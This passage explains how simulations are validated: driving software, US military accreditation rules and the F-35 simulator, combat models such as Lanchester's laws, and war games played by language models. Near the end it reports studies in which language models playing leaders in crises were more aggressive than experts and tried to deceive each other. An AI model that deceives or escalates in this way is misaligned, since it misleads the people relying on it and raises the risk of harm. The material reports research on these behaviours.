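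Open-ended simulation can find situations that nobody wrote down. In the Michigan tests, Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after planning a new path around a vehicle that edged in. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a list of scenarios would probably have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the problem, and the developers fixed it. The researchers also found that Autoware stopped at a green light for a car that was about to stop at its own red light, because Autoware ignored traffic signals when predicting what other cars would do.

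Both discoveries were new combinations of things already in the simulator. It contained roundabouts, traffic lights and impatient drivers, but the weather was always dry, so simulated driving there could not have revealed how a car handles a flooded road. Developers usually add such a scenario after a real car has encountered it. Waymo's cars, for example, had driven for years before one made a mistake when crossing traffic hid a police officer. Anyone can now write a test for that situation.

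## How military simulations are verified, validated and accredited

The US armed forces can use a simulation's results in a formal weapons test only after an official has accepted the simulation in writing for that purpose. They need simulations for much the same reasons as car makers. Live missiles are expensive, test ranges are too small for a large air battle, and potential enemies' newest radars aren't available to test against. The written procedure for deciding when a simulation is good enough makes a particular office responsible for each decision.

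### The rules and who applies them

The Department of Defense sets its general policy on simulations in Instruction 5000.61, which it reissued in September 2024. The instruction requires every simulation that supports a decision to be verified and validated throughout its life and accredited for a specific use.

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), known as Manual 5000.102, adds stricter rules for simulations that replace live data in official tests. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational tests, in which military crews try out a weapon in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which examine how much damage the weapon does and how well it survives being hit.

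*Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2012), the current edition of a Department of Defense standard known as MIL-STD-3022, contains templates for a verification and validation plan, a verification and validation report, an accreditation plan and an accreditation report.

The programme manager, who is responsible for developing and buying the weapon, also provides the money and test time. The simulation's manager develops and checks it. Each armed service has an operational test agency, separate from the people buying the weapon, that accredits the simulation. For programmes on its oversight list, the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reviews the plans and analyses the results itself.

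| Step | What people have to settle | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Which question the simulation will answer, and in what conditions | A working group under the programme manager; DOT&E approves the overall strategy |
| Acceptability criteria | How large an error is tolerable | The operational test agency |
| Referent | Which real-world data to compare with | The working group; the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on models of foreign forces |
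| Conceptual model | What the simulation includes and leaves out | The simulation's manager, with expert reviewers |
| Code and data | Whether the program and its inputs are correct | The simulation's manager |
| Comparison | How far the results differ from the referent | The simulation's manager; DOT&E checks independently |
| Limits | Where the results are unreliable | The simulation's manager, in the validation report |
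| Accreditation | Whether to accept the simulation for this use | The operational test agency, or the live-fire organisation for live-fire tests |

### From intended use to verified code

The statement of intended use has to be specific enough to test. In *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?*, Hall and Turner (2025) advise against writing "I need a missile flyout model". For a hypothetical anti-aircraft missile, an adequate statement would be that analysts will use the simulation to estimate how far the missile misses a target flying straight, at ranges of 5 and 20 kilometres in clear weather, to help decide whether to buy the missile.

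The test agency sets the acceptability criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. If it waited until the results were in, it could always choose a tolerance that the simulation met. Suppose the agency accepts an average error of up to 5 metres for the missile.

The next step is to validate the conceptual model. *Advance M&S in Acquisition T&E* (Cortes, Wong and colleagues, 2021), a report by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes this model as the assumptions, algorithms, relationships and data behind a simulation. The report puts its validation before the design work, when mistakes are still easy to correct. If the conceptual model leaves out wind, the simulation will too, even if the code has no errors.

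Verification then covers the code and the data. An older guidance note, DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, warns against using figures from a weapon's specification when measured ones exist. If the contract calls for a rocket motor that burns for six seconds but the real one burns for five and a half, a simulation that uses the contract figure will make every missile fly too far, even if its code has no errors.

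### Comparing the simulation with six live firings

The manual requires planners to work out in advance how much live data they need, for example with a power analysis, which calculates how likely a test is to detect an error of a given size. Suppose earlier firings suggest that real miss distances scatter around the simulation's predictions with a standard deviation of 2.5 metres. A standard t-test at the usual 5% level then has an 80% chance of detecting these average errors:

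| Live firings | Average error detected |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.2 metres |
| 6 | 3.6 metres |
| 12 | 2.2 metres |
| 24 | 1.5 metres |

Simply counting hits would be much less informative. If the simulation predicts that 90% of missiles hit and only 60% actually do, six firings have a 46% chance of revealing the difference.

The programme can afford six firings, three at each range. For each one, analysts run the simulation many times under the same conditions and subtract the average simulated miss distance from the real miss distance. The 95% interval is the range of average errors consistent with the firings.

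| Range | Real miss minus simulated miss, in metres | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | −2, 1, 1 | 0 | −4.3 to 4.3 |
| 20 km | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1.5 to 6.5 |
| Both together | all six | 2 | −0.7 to 4.7 |

Averaging across conditions, which DOT&E lists as a common mistake, hides the simulation's error at 20 kilometres. The simulation passes at 5 kilometres, but at 20 it predicts misses that are too small, and the error could be as large as 6.5 metres. When the firings are taken together, the t-test finds no significant difference, and the whole interval lies within the 5-metre tolerance.

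Finding no significant difference between the simulation and live firings is weak evidence that they agree, because the fewer missiles the testers fire, the less likely they are to detect a real difference. They need to check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference fits inside the tolerance.

The agency therefore accredits this version of the simulation for estimating average miss distance at 5 kilometres, against targets flying straight in clear weather, with a possible error of 4.3 metres. The accreditation does not cover 20 kilometres, turning targets or targets that release decoys. If the missile must miss by no more than 10 metres on average and the simulation predicts 4, the true average is at most 8.3 and the missile meets the requirement. If the simulation predicts 7, the true average could be as high as 11.3, and analysts need more live firings to decide whether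 the missile meets the requirement.

Engineers may find that the simulated missile has too little drag and increase the drag until the long-range results match. They can't then use the same three firings to prove that the correction worked, because the manual forbids validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. They have to fire more missiles. But if the range's tracking radar always reads two metres too far, even a hundred firings will contain that error.

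### Checking the parts as well as the whole

A simulation can also get the right answer for the wrong reasons. Hall and Turner describe a comparison between a simulated missile and a real test flight in which both missiles steered towards the target and missed. The simulated missile missed by half as much as the real one, and the two flew very different paths.

To find out why, the analysts compared parts of the simulation with recordings from the flight. Errors in the simulated autopilot contributed to errors in sideways acceleration. Between two and five seconds into the flight, the real missile's accelerometer readings were so noisy that the analysts trusted the simulation more. They then fed the real missile's recorded guidance commands into the simulation. The simulated missile pitched up slightly more during the first ten seconds but still flew lower than the real one, which pointed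 to an error in thrust or drag.

Checking the parts of a simulation separately is often the only affordable way to use scarce data, since a laboratory can test an autopilot without firing a missile. But it doesn't replace checking the whole simulation. DOT&E considers it more important that the combined parts adequately represent the real system, because accurate models of a radar and a missile can still exchange data incorrectly.

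### Why accreditation applies to one use, and how much checking is enough

Whether those flight errors matter depends on what the simulation is for. Hall and Turner suggest that a simulator for training missile operators may only need to show correctly whether a target is within reach and roughly how long the missile will take to arrive. An analyst choosing a warhead needs an accurate miss distance. DOT&E's note therefore requires a new accreditation for each new use, although earlier evidence can shorten the work.

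The department also tells its staff to match the amount of checking to the risk, which is the chance that the simulation is wrong in a way that matters, multiplied by the cost of acting on the error. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the missile simulation is badly wrong. If engineers only use it to position cameras on a test range, an error might force them to repeat a $50,000 test, so the expected loss is $5,000. If the Pentagon relies on it to buy $2 billion worth of missiles, which would be useless if the simulation is badly wrong, the expected loss is $200 million. Another live firing at $1 million would be wasteful in the first case, but worth the money in the second if it lowers the chance of a wrong purchase by more than 0.05 percentage points.

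Planners have to guess the 10% chance of error before they have done the validation meant to estimate it. The Navy process that Hall and Turner describe replaces this number with expert ratings of ten characteristics, including the input data, how well the simulation matches real results, and the quality of the documentation. If the remaining risk is low, the reviewers recommend full accreditation. Otherwise they may recommend accreditation with limits, accreditation after changes, or no accreditation. The accrediting official can pay for more checks or accept the risk.

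People running a programme on a tight budget can persuade themselves to rate its risk as low. Hall and Turner, who work for a contractor that supports the Navy's process, explain the method but do not test whether the ratings predict which simulations later prove wrong.

### Face validity

When live data are scarce, validators ask experts whether the simulation behaves as they expect. A simulation that passes has face validity. Hall and Turner recommend giving the experts whatever test data exist, along with a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the results change as each input changes. For example, if the analysis shows a missile flying further through denser air, an expert will know that something is wrong.

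Experts can also compare the simulation with a more trusted one, a method called benchmarking. In Hall and Turner's example, analysts checked a model of how air absorbs infrared light against MODTRAN, an industry standard. The results were similar but not identical, and experts had to judge whether the differences mattered. Benchmarking can't reveal a mistake that both simulations share.

Hall and Turner warn that expert review panels drift into discussing how the members would have built the simulation themselves. They prefer fewer than eight or ten active participants, and they accept that a panel may include people for political reasons, as long as enough members know the subject.

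A more basic weakness is that serious errors can look normal. The hypothetical missile's 4-metre error at 20 kilometres would be less than half a pixel on a screen 2,000 pixels wide. Experts have also usually learned from the same exercises and textbooks as the people who built the simulation, so their agreement is not fully independent. And they have no experience of weapons or tactics that nobody has used, which is a particular problem for simulations of whole wars.

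DOT&E's note treats face validation as a supplement to statistical comparison with live data. Hall and Turner give experts a larger role, arguing that experts must make the final judgement even when test data are plentiful. They are right that no statistical test can decide whether a 4-metre error matters to a pilot. This justifies having experts interpret measured errors, but not relying on them to spot errors by eye.

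### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 is a stealth fighter flown by the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Testing it properly meant flying it against large numbers of the latest air defences, which no open-air range could provide. The test plan therefore called for 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), a simulator at a naval air station in Maryland. These made up 42% of the required mission trials, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter in its 2022 annual report.

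The simulator was six years late. In its 2021 chapter under the same title, DOT&E traces the delays to 2015, when the Pentagon took the work over from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, and expected to finish in 2017. The government team underestimated the effort needed to combine F-35 In-A-Box, Lockheed's digital model of the aircraft, with many other models and get the result accredited. The schedule then slipped by nearly a year every year. In May 2021, three university research centres concluded in an independent review that the project needed more money and staff.

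By October 2022, the accrediting authority had rated 74% of the validation packages for individual components as likely to pass. The team was still checking whether the models worked together correctly, and DOT&E predicted that these checks would uncover more faults.

The F-35 Executive Committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, according to DOT&E's 2023 chapter. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, including some in the models of the aircraft, the battlefield and enemy weapons. DOT&E examined the measures meant to compensate for them, judged that the trials would be adequate and let them go ahead. The last trial was on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency.

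AFOTEC says it finalised the accreditation itself, but DOT&E says the committee decided after the test agencies made a recommendation. Under the manual issued the following year, the test agency makes the decision.

Accrediting a simulator despite 65 deficiencies can be reasonable, because dozens of faults may have no effect on the trials. But a single error in an enemy radar's range could invalidate every trial. Outsiders can't tell whether the deficiencies affected the results here, because DOT&E's final assessment of the aircraft, from February 2024, is classified. DOT&E says the assessment supported the review that led to approval of full-rate production in March 2024. By the time the trials ended, however, manufacturers had already built 628 F-35s for the US services, so the results came too late to influence the purchase of those aircraft.

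The accreditation also covered only one configuration of the aircraft. Later software needs a new version of F-35 In-A-Box and another round of validation. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 chapter, *F-35 Lightning II*, puts the next accreditation in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The aircraft software covered by that accreditation first flew in December 2021, so the accredited simulation would arrive about five years later. DOT&E also calls it unacceptable that the programme has contracted for too few future versions of the aircraft model.

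### When the weapon contains a learned component

The Department of Defense issued a companion manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), on the same day as the simulation manual. In February 2025 it followed with a guidebook on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The steps from intended use to accreditation still make sense for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but several become harder.

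Suppose the missile has a trained network that distinguishes aircraft from decoy flares in infrared images. If the simulated drag is slightly wrong, the missile moves by a few metres, and engineers can calculate roughly how far. But a small error in the simulated glow of a flare may have no effect, or it may make the network choose the flare, so that the missile misses by a kilometre. The acceptability criteria therefore have to cover the network's choices as well as physical quantities. Testers can show the network real and simulated images of the same scene and count how often its choice differs, as developers of driving simulators do.

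Learned components also make it harder to extend results to new conditions. The Department of Defense sometimes allows analysts to use physical laws to extend live test results to conditions in which nobody has fired the weapon. An engineer who has measured drag at two speeds, for example, can often calculate it for a speed in between. But no physical law predicts how a trained network will classify a flare in haze from how it classifies one in clear air. The guidebook warns that testers can't safely generalise from particular tests of many AI components. A test agency would therefore have to limit accreditation to conditions close to those in which it has live data, or accept much greater uncertainty.

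The manual applies its ban on validating with training data to the simulation, but the ban also needs to cover the training data of the network under test. If engineers used infrared recordings from one series of flights both to train the network and to build the simulated images, the network will probably do well in the simulator because the images resemble its training data. Testers need recordings that neither the network's developers nor the simulation's developers have used.

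Choices are also harder to score than trajectories. Suppose an autonomous aircraft breaks off an attack because its sensors show a blurred vehicle that could be an ambulance. If the vehicle was a rocket launcher, the outcome is bad, but the decision may still have been right given the sensor data. Another aircraft might attack on equally poor evidence, happen to hit a launcher and be scored as a success. Testers therefore have to record what the system sensed and judge whether its choice was reasonable at the time. They usually rely on expert judgement, which has all the weaknesses of face validity, and if the system is a trained network, the experts may have no usable reasons to assess.

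Finally, validation records must identify the exact version that analysts checked. Developers can retrain a neural network in days, and retraining can change its behaviour in every situation at once. Even the F-35's conventional software changes faster than the Pentagon can validate the matching simulation.

### Cuts at the test office

Early in 2025, DOT&E acknowledged in its annual report that the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to test major weapons against AI and other new technologies, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). DOT&E expected the new manuals to help but asked for more resources.

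Four months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within a week. By September 2025, the office was back up to 45 posts. These figures come from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

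DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E removed others because it decided that it no longer needed to watch them. The remaining staff told the GAO that they now cover more weapons, often outside their own fields.

The manual's strongest outside checks apply only to programmes on that list. DOT&E approves their simulation strategy, receives their validation plans at least 30 days before a test and analyses the results itself. When a programme leaves the list, its own armed service makes the decision. That service's test agency is separate from the buyers but answers to the same leadership.

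In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said that the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk to troops who would otherwise wait for them. Delay does cause problems, and the JSE is an obvious example. But DOT&E attributes that delay mainly to a badly underestimated engineering job, and having fewer reviewers would not have finished the simulator sooner. The GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

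The public can now see less of the evidence too. By August 2026 DOT&E had put its annual reports, including those from past years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of US weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps ensure that serious defects get fixed. DOT&E had published the JSE's delays and 65 deficiencies in these annual reports.

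## What validity can mean when there is no real war to compare with

Analysts who doubt a missile simulation can ask for more live firings, but nobody can stage a war to check a war simulation. Governments still use these simulations when deciding how many divisions to keep or which aircraft to scrap. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US armed forces, wrote some of the most useful early papers on what validation can mean for such simulations.

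### The base of sand

In December 1989, a small group of experienced modellers from RAND, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory met to discuss the state of combat modelling. In the paper that followed, *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) called the Pentagon's approach "fatally flawed". They wrote that the Pentagon was enthusiastic about faster computers and networked war games but took far too little interest in whether the models inside them were right.

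Their main complaint was that hardly anyone collected data. The armed services often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one but faster, or because it matched the impressions of the most senior officer involved. Some models predicted loss rates far higher than any in the historical record, even though they looked rigorous because they calculated every exchange of fire between individual weapons.

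Bad models had practical consequences. In 1989, when NATO was considering deep cuts, policymakers asked how few divisions could still hold its front. Analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45, and at first the people presenting these estimates did not acknowledge the disagreement. In November 1990, the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, but most of the analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

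The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) traces these complaints back to a 1975 RAND study by John Stockfisch, who wanted a large share of the people building models to collect evidence instead. Davis and Blumenthal questioned the word "validation" because it suggests a precision that military science doesn't have. They preferred "evaluation", and they wanted the office sponsoring each study to judge whether a model suited that study. They feared that a central authority handing out approvals would mostly create bureaucratic trouble.

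### Four conditions for testing a prediction

In *Is it you or your model talking?*, Hodges and Dewar offered a framework for validation that considers the situation before the model. People can test a model's predictions only if they can observe and measure the situation. Its structure must stay constant, both over time and when conditions that the model leaves out vary. It must also be possible to collect plenty of data.

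A missile test comes close to meeting all four conditions. A theatre-level war, in which whole armies and air forces fight across a region, does not:

| Condition | Missile test | Future theatre-level war |
|---|---|---|
| Observable and measurable | Radar and onboard instruments record the flight | People can count losses, but can hardly measure morale, surprise or a commander's reasoning |
| Constant over time | The same type of missile flies much the same way next month | Both sides change their weapons and tactics, partly in response to each other |
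| Constant when omitted conditions vary | Few things outside the model affect the flight | Alliances, politics and leadership can decide the outcome, and most models leave them out |
| Plenty of data | Another firing costs money | The war happens once, if at all |

The lack of data is the most obvious obstacle, but more data would not remove the others. A war long enough to produce good statistics would also give both armies time to change how they fight, so the figures from its first year might be a poor guide to its third.

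### What a bad model is good for

Hodges thought that analysts could still use models that fail these conditions, as long as they were honest about how. By a "bad model", Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, means one that data contradict, one that is grossly implausible in some respect, or one that data neither support nor refute. He puts most combat models in this class and lists six legitimate uses for them:

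| Use | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | A program that shows where an air force's broken and usable spare parts are | It reads and displays the data correctly |
| Part of an automatic management system | A repair schedule based on a crude model of part failures | The schedule works when people measure it in practice |
| Arguing from a favourable case | Rejecting a weapon that does badly even in a simulation that flatters it | Reality is harsher than the simulation in the ways that matter |
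| Thinking and forming hypotheses | A surprising result that sends an analyst to look for evidence | Somebody checks the result against the world |
| Selling an idea | A simulation that illustrates a proposal | The proposal has support that does not come from the model |
| Training | An exercise that exaggerates a danger so that crews learn to avoid it | The trainees learn the intended behaviour |

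The spare-parts example comes from RAND's DRIVE programs, which scheduled repairs for the US Air Force using a model that treated part failures as more predictable than decades of data showed them to be. This didn't matter much if the depots ended up with the right parts. But nobody could properly test the schedule by running it against the same failure model, because that would be the easiest test for it to pass.

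The third use can support a firm conclusion. In JANUS, an Army combat simulation, a new weapon works as its makers advertise and nothing breaks down unexpectedly. If the weapon performs badly even under these conditions, it will probably perform worse in a war, so analysts can reject it. They can't use JANUS to recommend a weapon, because good results may only reflect the favourable conditions.

Hodges was more suspicious of the common defence that a model provides "insight". Users of a bad model can learn only what follows from its assumptions, and they still have to find out whether those assumptions are true. He accepted that people could build a model purely to organise their ideas, but every policy model he had seen was meant to influence a decision.

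### Lanchester's square law

The oldest mathematical model of attrition shows how much can depend on a number that nobody knows. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published it during the First World War. Suppose two forces of size A and B shoot at each other, every soldier can aim at any surviving enemy, and each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies firing:

dA/dt = −βB
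dB/dt = −αA

Here α is the effectiveness of a soldier in force A, and β that of a soldier in force B. Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes their right-hand sides equal, so the quantity

αA² − βB²

stays the same throughout the battle. This is the square law. If 1,000 soldiers meet 800 equally effective ones and both sides fight to the end, the larger force wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors. It has lost only 400 soldiers while destroying 800.

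The battle is a draw if the smaller force is more effective by a factor of (1,000/800)², which is 1.5625. Better soldiers can therefore make up for smaller numbers, but they have to be 56% better to offset an enemy only 25% larger. The outcome changes quickly near that point:

| Effectiveness of the smaller force, relative to the larger | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Larger force | 600 |
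| 30% higher | Larger force | 410 |
| 50% higher | Larger force | 200 |
| 56% higher | Draw | 0 |
| 70% higher | Smaller force | 228 |
| Twice as high | Smaller force | 374 |

"Effectiveness" here includes training, weapons, terrain, leadership and the will to fight. An analyst who estimates the smaller force's advantage at between 30% and 70% knows a good deal about the two armies but still can't predict the winner.

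The form of the law is uncertain too. If soldiers fire into an area without seeing individual targets, a larger force also gives the enemy more people to hit. Each side's losses then depend on both A and B, and the unchanging quantity becomes αA − βB. Under this linear law, the smaller force needs soldiers who are only 25% more effective to draw. If they are 40% more effective, the larger force wins with 322 survivors under the square law, but the smaller force wins with 86 under the linear law. Hodges observed that many modellers think only their parameter values are uncertain, although asking a few questions would show that the structure is uncertain as well.

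### Tests against Kursk, the Ardennes and other battles

Historians have compiled daily records of strengths and losses for two large Second World War battles, Kursk (1943) and the Ardennes (1944–45). In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) used these records to compare the square law, the linear law and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, not the enemy's. None of the three fitted particularly well or was consistently better than the others. Many different versions of the equations fitted about equally well, which explained why earlier researchers had found different "best" laws for the Ardennes.

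This can happen because analysts choose the coefficients after seeing the losses. If the two armies' strengths change little from day to day, all three laws predict nearly constant daily losses, and with a suitable coefficient any of them can match the average. The laws may still predict different losses for another battle in which the armies' strengths are different.

Davis and Blumenthal found a similar problem with simpler comparisons. Historically, the raw ratio of the two sides' forces had no relationship to who won. Results made sense once analysts allowed for terrain, preparation, organisation and training, but some of those factors may be impossible to know before the fighting starts, so the models sometimes described past battles better than they could predict future ones.

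Some military historians nevertheless regard past battles as the only real test. The Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017) considers a model valid only if it consistently reproduces who won, how fast each side lost troops and how fast the attackers advanced. Correct code, plausible logic and an experienced officer's approval don't count as validation. The obvious objection is that old battles are badly documented and were fought with old weapons.

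The historians are right that failing this test is informative. A model that predicts losses several times higher than any army has suffered is probably wrong about future wars too, unless its users can explain what has changed. Success is weaker evidence, because a model with enough adjustable factors can reproduce many battles. As with missile firings, the battles used for testing must therefore differ from those used for fitting. Even then, success doesn't show that the same relationships will hold in a war with drones and precision missiles.

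### When a larger force loses

Many modellers accept that they can't predict the outcome of a war, but believe that their models can compare two options. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997) points out that this works only if a model is monotonic, meaning that giving one side more combat power never makes its result worse. The original RAND report of the same title (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) showed that even a simple combat model can fail this requirement when commanders decide whether to send reinforcements based on the state of the battle.

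A toy battle shows how this happens. Red starts with 1,200 soldiers. Each day, each side loses a number of soldiers equal to 20% of the enemy's strength that morning. Blue has 520 soldiers in reserve, and its commander calls them on the first morning when Red outnumbers Blue by at least three to two. The reserves arrive the next morning.

If Blue starts with 800 soldiers, the ratio is exactly three to two, so the commander calls the reserve at once. The next morning Blue has 800 − 240 + 520 = 1,080 soldiers and Red has 1,040. Blue wins because the larger side always wins when both sides are equally effective.

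If Blue starts with 810 soldiers, the ratio of Red to Blue is slightly below three to two, and the commander waits. By the next morning Blue is down to 570 against Red's 1,038, and the commander calls the reserve. When it arrives a day later, Blue has 882 soldiers and Red has 924. Blue loses because starting with ten more soldiers delayed the call for the reserve.

| Blue's starting force | When the commander first calls the reserve | Winner |
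|---|---|---|
| Up to 766 | At once | Red |
| 767 to 800 | At once | Blue |
| 801 to 838 | One day later | Red |
| 839 or more | At least one day later, or never | Blue |

Real commanders do sometimes wait too long because their position looks safe, so the reversal isn't absurd. But the threshold of exactly 801 soldiers comes from the rule in the program and has no counterpart in real armies. An analyst who compared only 800 and 810 soldiers would conclude that reinforcing Blue was a mistake.

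Dewar and colleagues found that such reversals could be widespread in their model, and they traced them to mathematical chaos, in which a tiny difference at the start can grow until it changes the result. Reversals with this cause are hard to remove. Dewar and colleagues also showed that larger and more complex models can have them too.

Adding chance to the model is one remedy, but Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, found that the results can depend heavily on where modellers put the randomness and how much they add. In the toy battle, extra soldiers can still make Blue more likely to lose even when the commander's threshold varies randomly from run to run. If every threshold between 1.4 and 1.6 is equally likely, Blue's chance of winning is about 82% when it starts with 767 soldiers, falls to 16% at 838, and jumps to 100% at 839.

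Reversals also weaken Hodges's argument from a favourable case. Analysts who reject a weapon because it did badly in a simulation that favoured it assume that favourable conditions improve its results. In a non-monotonic model, the weapon might do badly because the conditions were too favourable, just as Blue loses with 810 soldiers. The analysts would need to test it in less favourable conditions as well before rejecting it.

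### Looking for conclusions that survive the uncertainty

Steven Bankes, another RAND analyst, proposed a different use of models, called exploratory modelling, in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992). Each run is a computational experiment that shows what would happen if a particular set of assumptions were true. Analysts run the model with many plausible sets of assumptions and look for conclusions that hold across them.

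Suppose the weaker army in the earlier example can afford either 200 more soldiers or training that makes its existing 800 soldiers 25% more effective. We can't tell whether either option would win the war, because nobody knows how effective the soldiers are now. But under the square law, the extra soldiers multiply the army's fighting strength, βB², by 1.25², or about 1.56, while the training multiplies it by only 1.25. Under the linear law, both options multiply fighting strength by 1.25. The extra soldiers are therefore at least as good as the training under both laws, whatever the value of β.

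An analyst could recommend the extra soldiers on this basis without claiming to predict any battle. But the recommendation does not hold under the logarithmic law, where extra soldiers inflict no extra losses on the enemy. Under that law, if each side gives up after losing the same fraction of its force, only the training affects who wins. Lucas and Turkes found no consistent reason to prefer the other two laws to this one, so leaving it out would be hard to justify.

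Exploration therefore has the same weakness as a list of driving scenarios, because it covers only the possibilities that somebody included. Running a million combinations of parameters in one model can look thorough but still test only one theory of combat. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) emphasises connecting the experiments to a study's conclusions. For the two armies, that means explaining why the chosen laws and ranges cover what could plausibly happen. Others can criticise this explanation without waiting for a war.

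### Different kinds of validity

Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, say validation is relatively straightforward when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data, but point out that planners often have neither. Davis, who also co-wrote the base of sand paper, came to treat validity separately for five purposes: description, explanation, reproducing the past, exploration and prediction.

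This distinction helps show what each piece of evidence supports. Accurate lists of each side's units and positions are evidence that a model is valid for description. The fits to Kursk and the Ardennes show how well the laws reproduce the past, but they can't establish which explanation of the losses is right, because several laws fitted about equally well. A model may be valid for exploration if it includes the factors that could change the result and lets analysts vary them. None of this makes a model valid for prediction, which would require the conditions that a future war doesn't meet.

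Davis also insisted on including "soft" factors such as morale and the quality of command, which some modellers leave out because nobody can measure them well. In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, Davis (2010) rejects the view that including them makes a model less rigorous, and wants analysts to take uncertainty seriously from the start. Leaving morale out amounts to assuming that it makes no difference, yet under the square law a moderate difference in effectiveness can reverse the result.

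### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, because natural systems are open, meaning that influences the model leaves out can always affect the result. This well-known philosophical objection applies to far more than war. The paper uses "verify" to mean establishing truth, which is stricter than the engineering sense.

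Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but she isn't at home. An observer might conclude that the statement was false, although it truthfully described her intention and left out only whatever called her away. A failed prediction may therefore mean that the theory is wrong or that something outside it interfered. A successful prediction doesn't prove the theory either, since a different theory may predict the same thing. They conclude that observations can only partly confirm a model.

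This argument is correct about truth, but it doesn't distinguish the missile simulation from the war simulation. Air is an open system too, and an unexpected gust can spoil any firing. The practical difference is that nobody can repeat a war, while engineers can fire a missile again in similar conditions and measure how large the errors usually are.

### War games with language models as players

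In a war game, people make some or all of the main decisions and use a map or a computer to work out the results. Expert players are expensive and hard to schedule, so researchers have begun replacing them with language models. In these games, the model of the fighting and the artificial players each need validation.

So far, researchers have little evidence for the second. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025) reviewed social simulations in which language models play the people in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* Many studies relied entirely on face validity, which is whether the results look believable, and Larooij and Törnberg considered even the most careful validation inadequate. Believability is an especially weak test here because language models learn from human writing to produce text that sounds human, so a simulated general can sound authentic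 while giving an order that no real general would give.

A better method is to give people and language models the same game. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human vs. Machine*, with 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but individual actions differed significantly, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on the model and on whether it decided for a whole team or first wrote out a discussion among the players.

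The researchers also varied the descriptions of the players, but describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' decisions. This is a serious defect for a war game, because analysts often want to know how a different kind of leader would respond. A game that matches the average decisions of a group of experts could still be useless for answering that question.

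Newer models can play much more elaborate games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them play opposing national leaders in nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. None chose to give in or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Payne considers such games a powerful tool for strategic analysis, provided that researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

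Repeating a game many times doesn't provide that calibration. A thousand games with one language model give a precise estimate of what that model does, much as a thousand runs of Lanchester's equations give a precise answer that may be wrong. The games all share the model's training and biases, so they don't amount to a thousand independent opinions. As with driving software, each new version of the model would need a fresh comparison with people.

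Replaying real crises has another drawback. A language model's training data probably includes many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, so if the model makes the same choices as Kennedy, it may be reproducing them from those accounts. Changing the names and places helps only if the model no longer recognises the story. Crises that happened after its training ended would make a cleaner test, but there are few of them, and governments keep much of their decision-making secret.

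Comparing a language model with expert players avoids this problem if the scenario is new, and researchers can collect as much data as they can pay for. It can show that the model is an adequate substitute for a person in a war game. But the experts know that nobody will die if they choose badly, and there is no way to check whether they would make the same choices in a real war.

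## Testing general-purpose AI: which methods carry over

A language model that plays a general in a war game has one task, and researchers can compare it with people doing the same task. When a company releases that model to the public, users choose its tasks, and the company can't list them in advance. Most methods that car makers and armed forces use assume a known task. Some still work for a general-purpose model, but usually for only part of the problem.

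### Users decide what the inputs are

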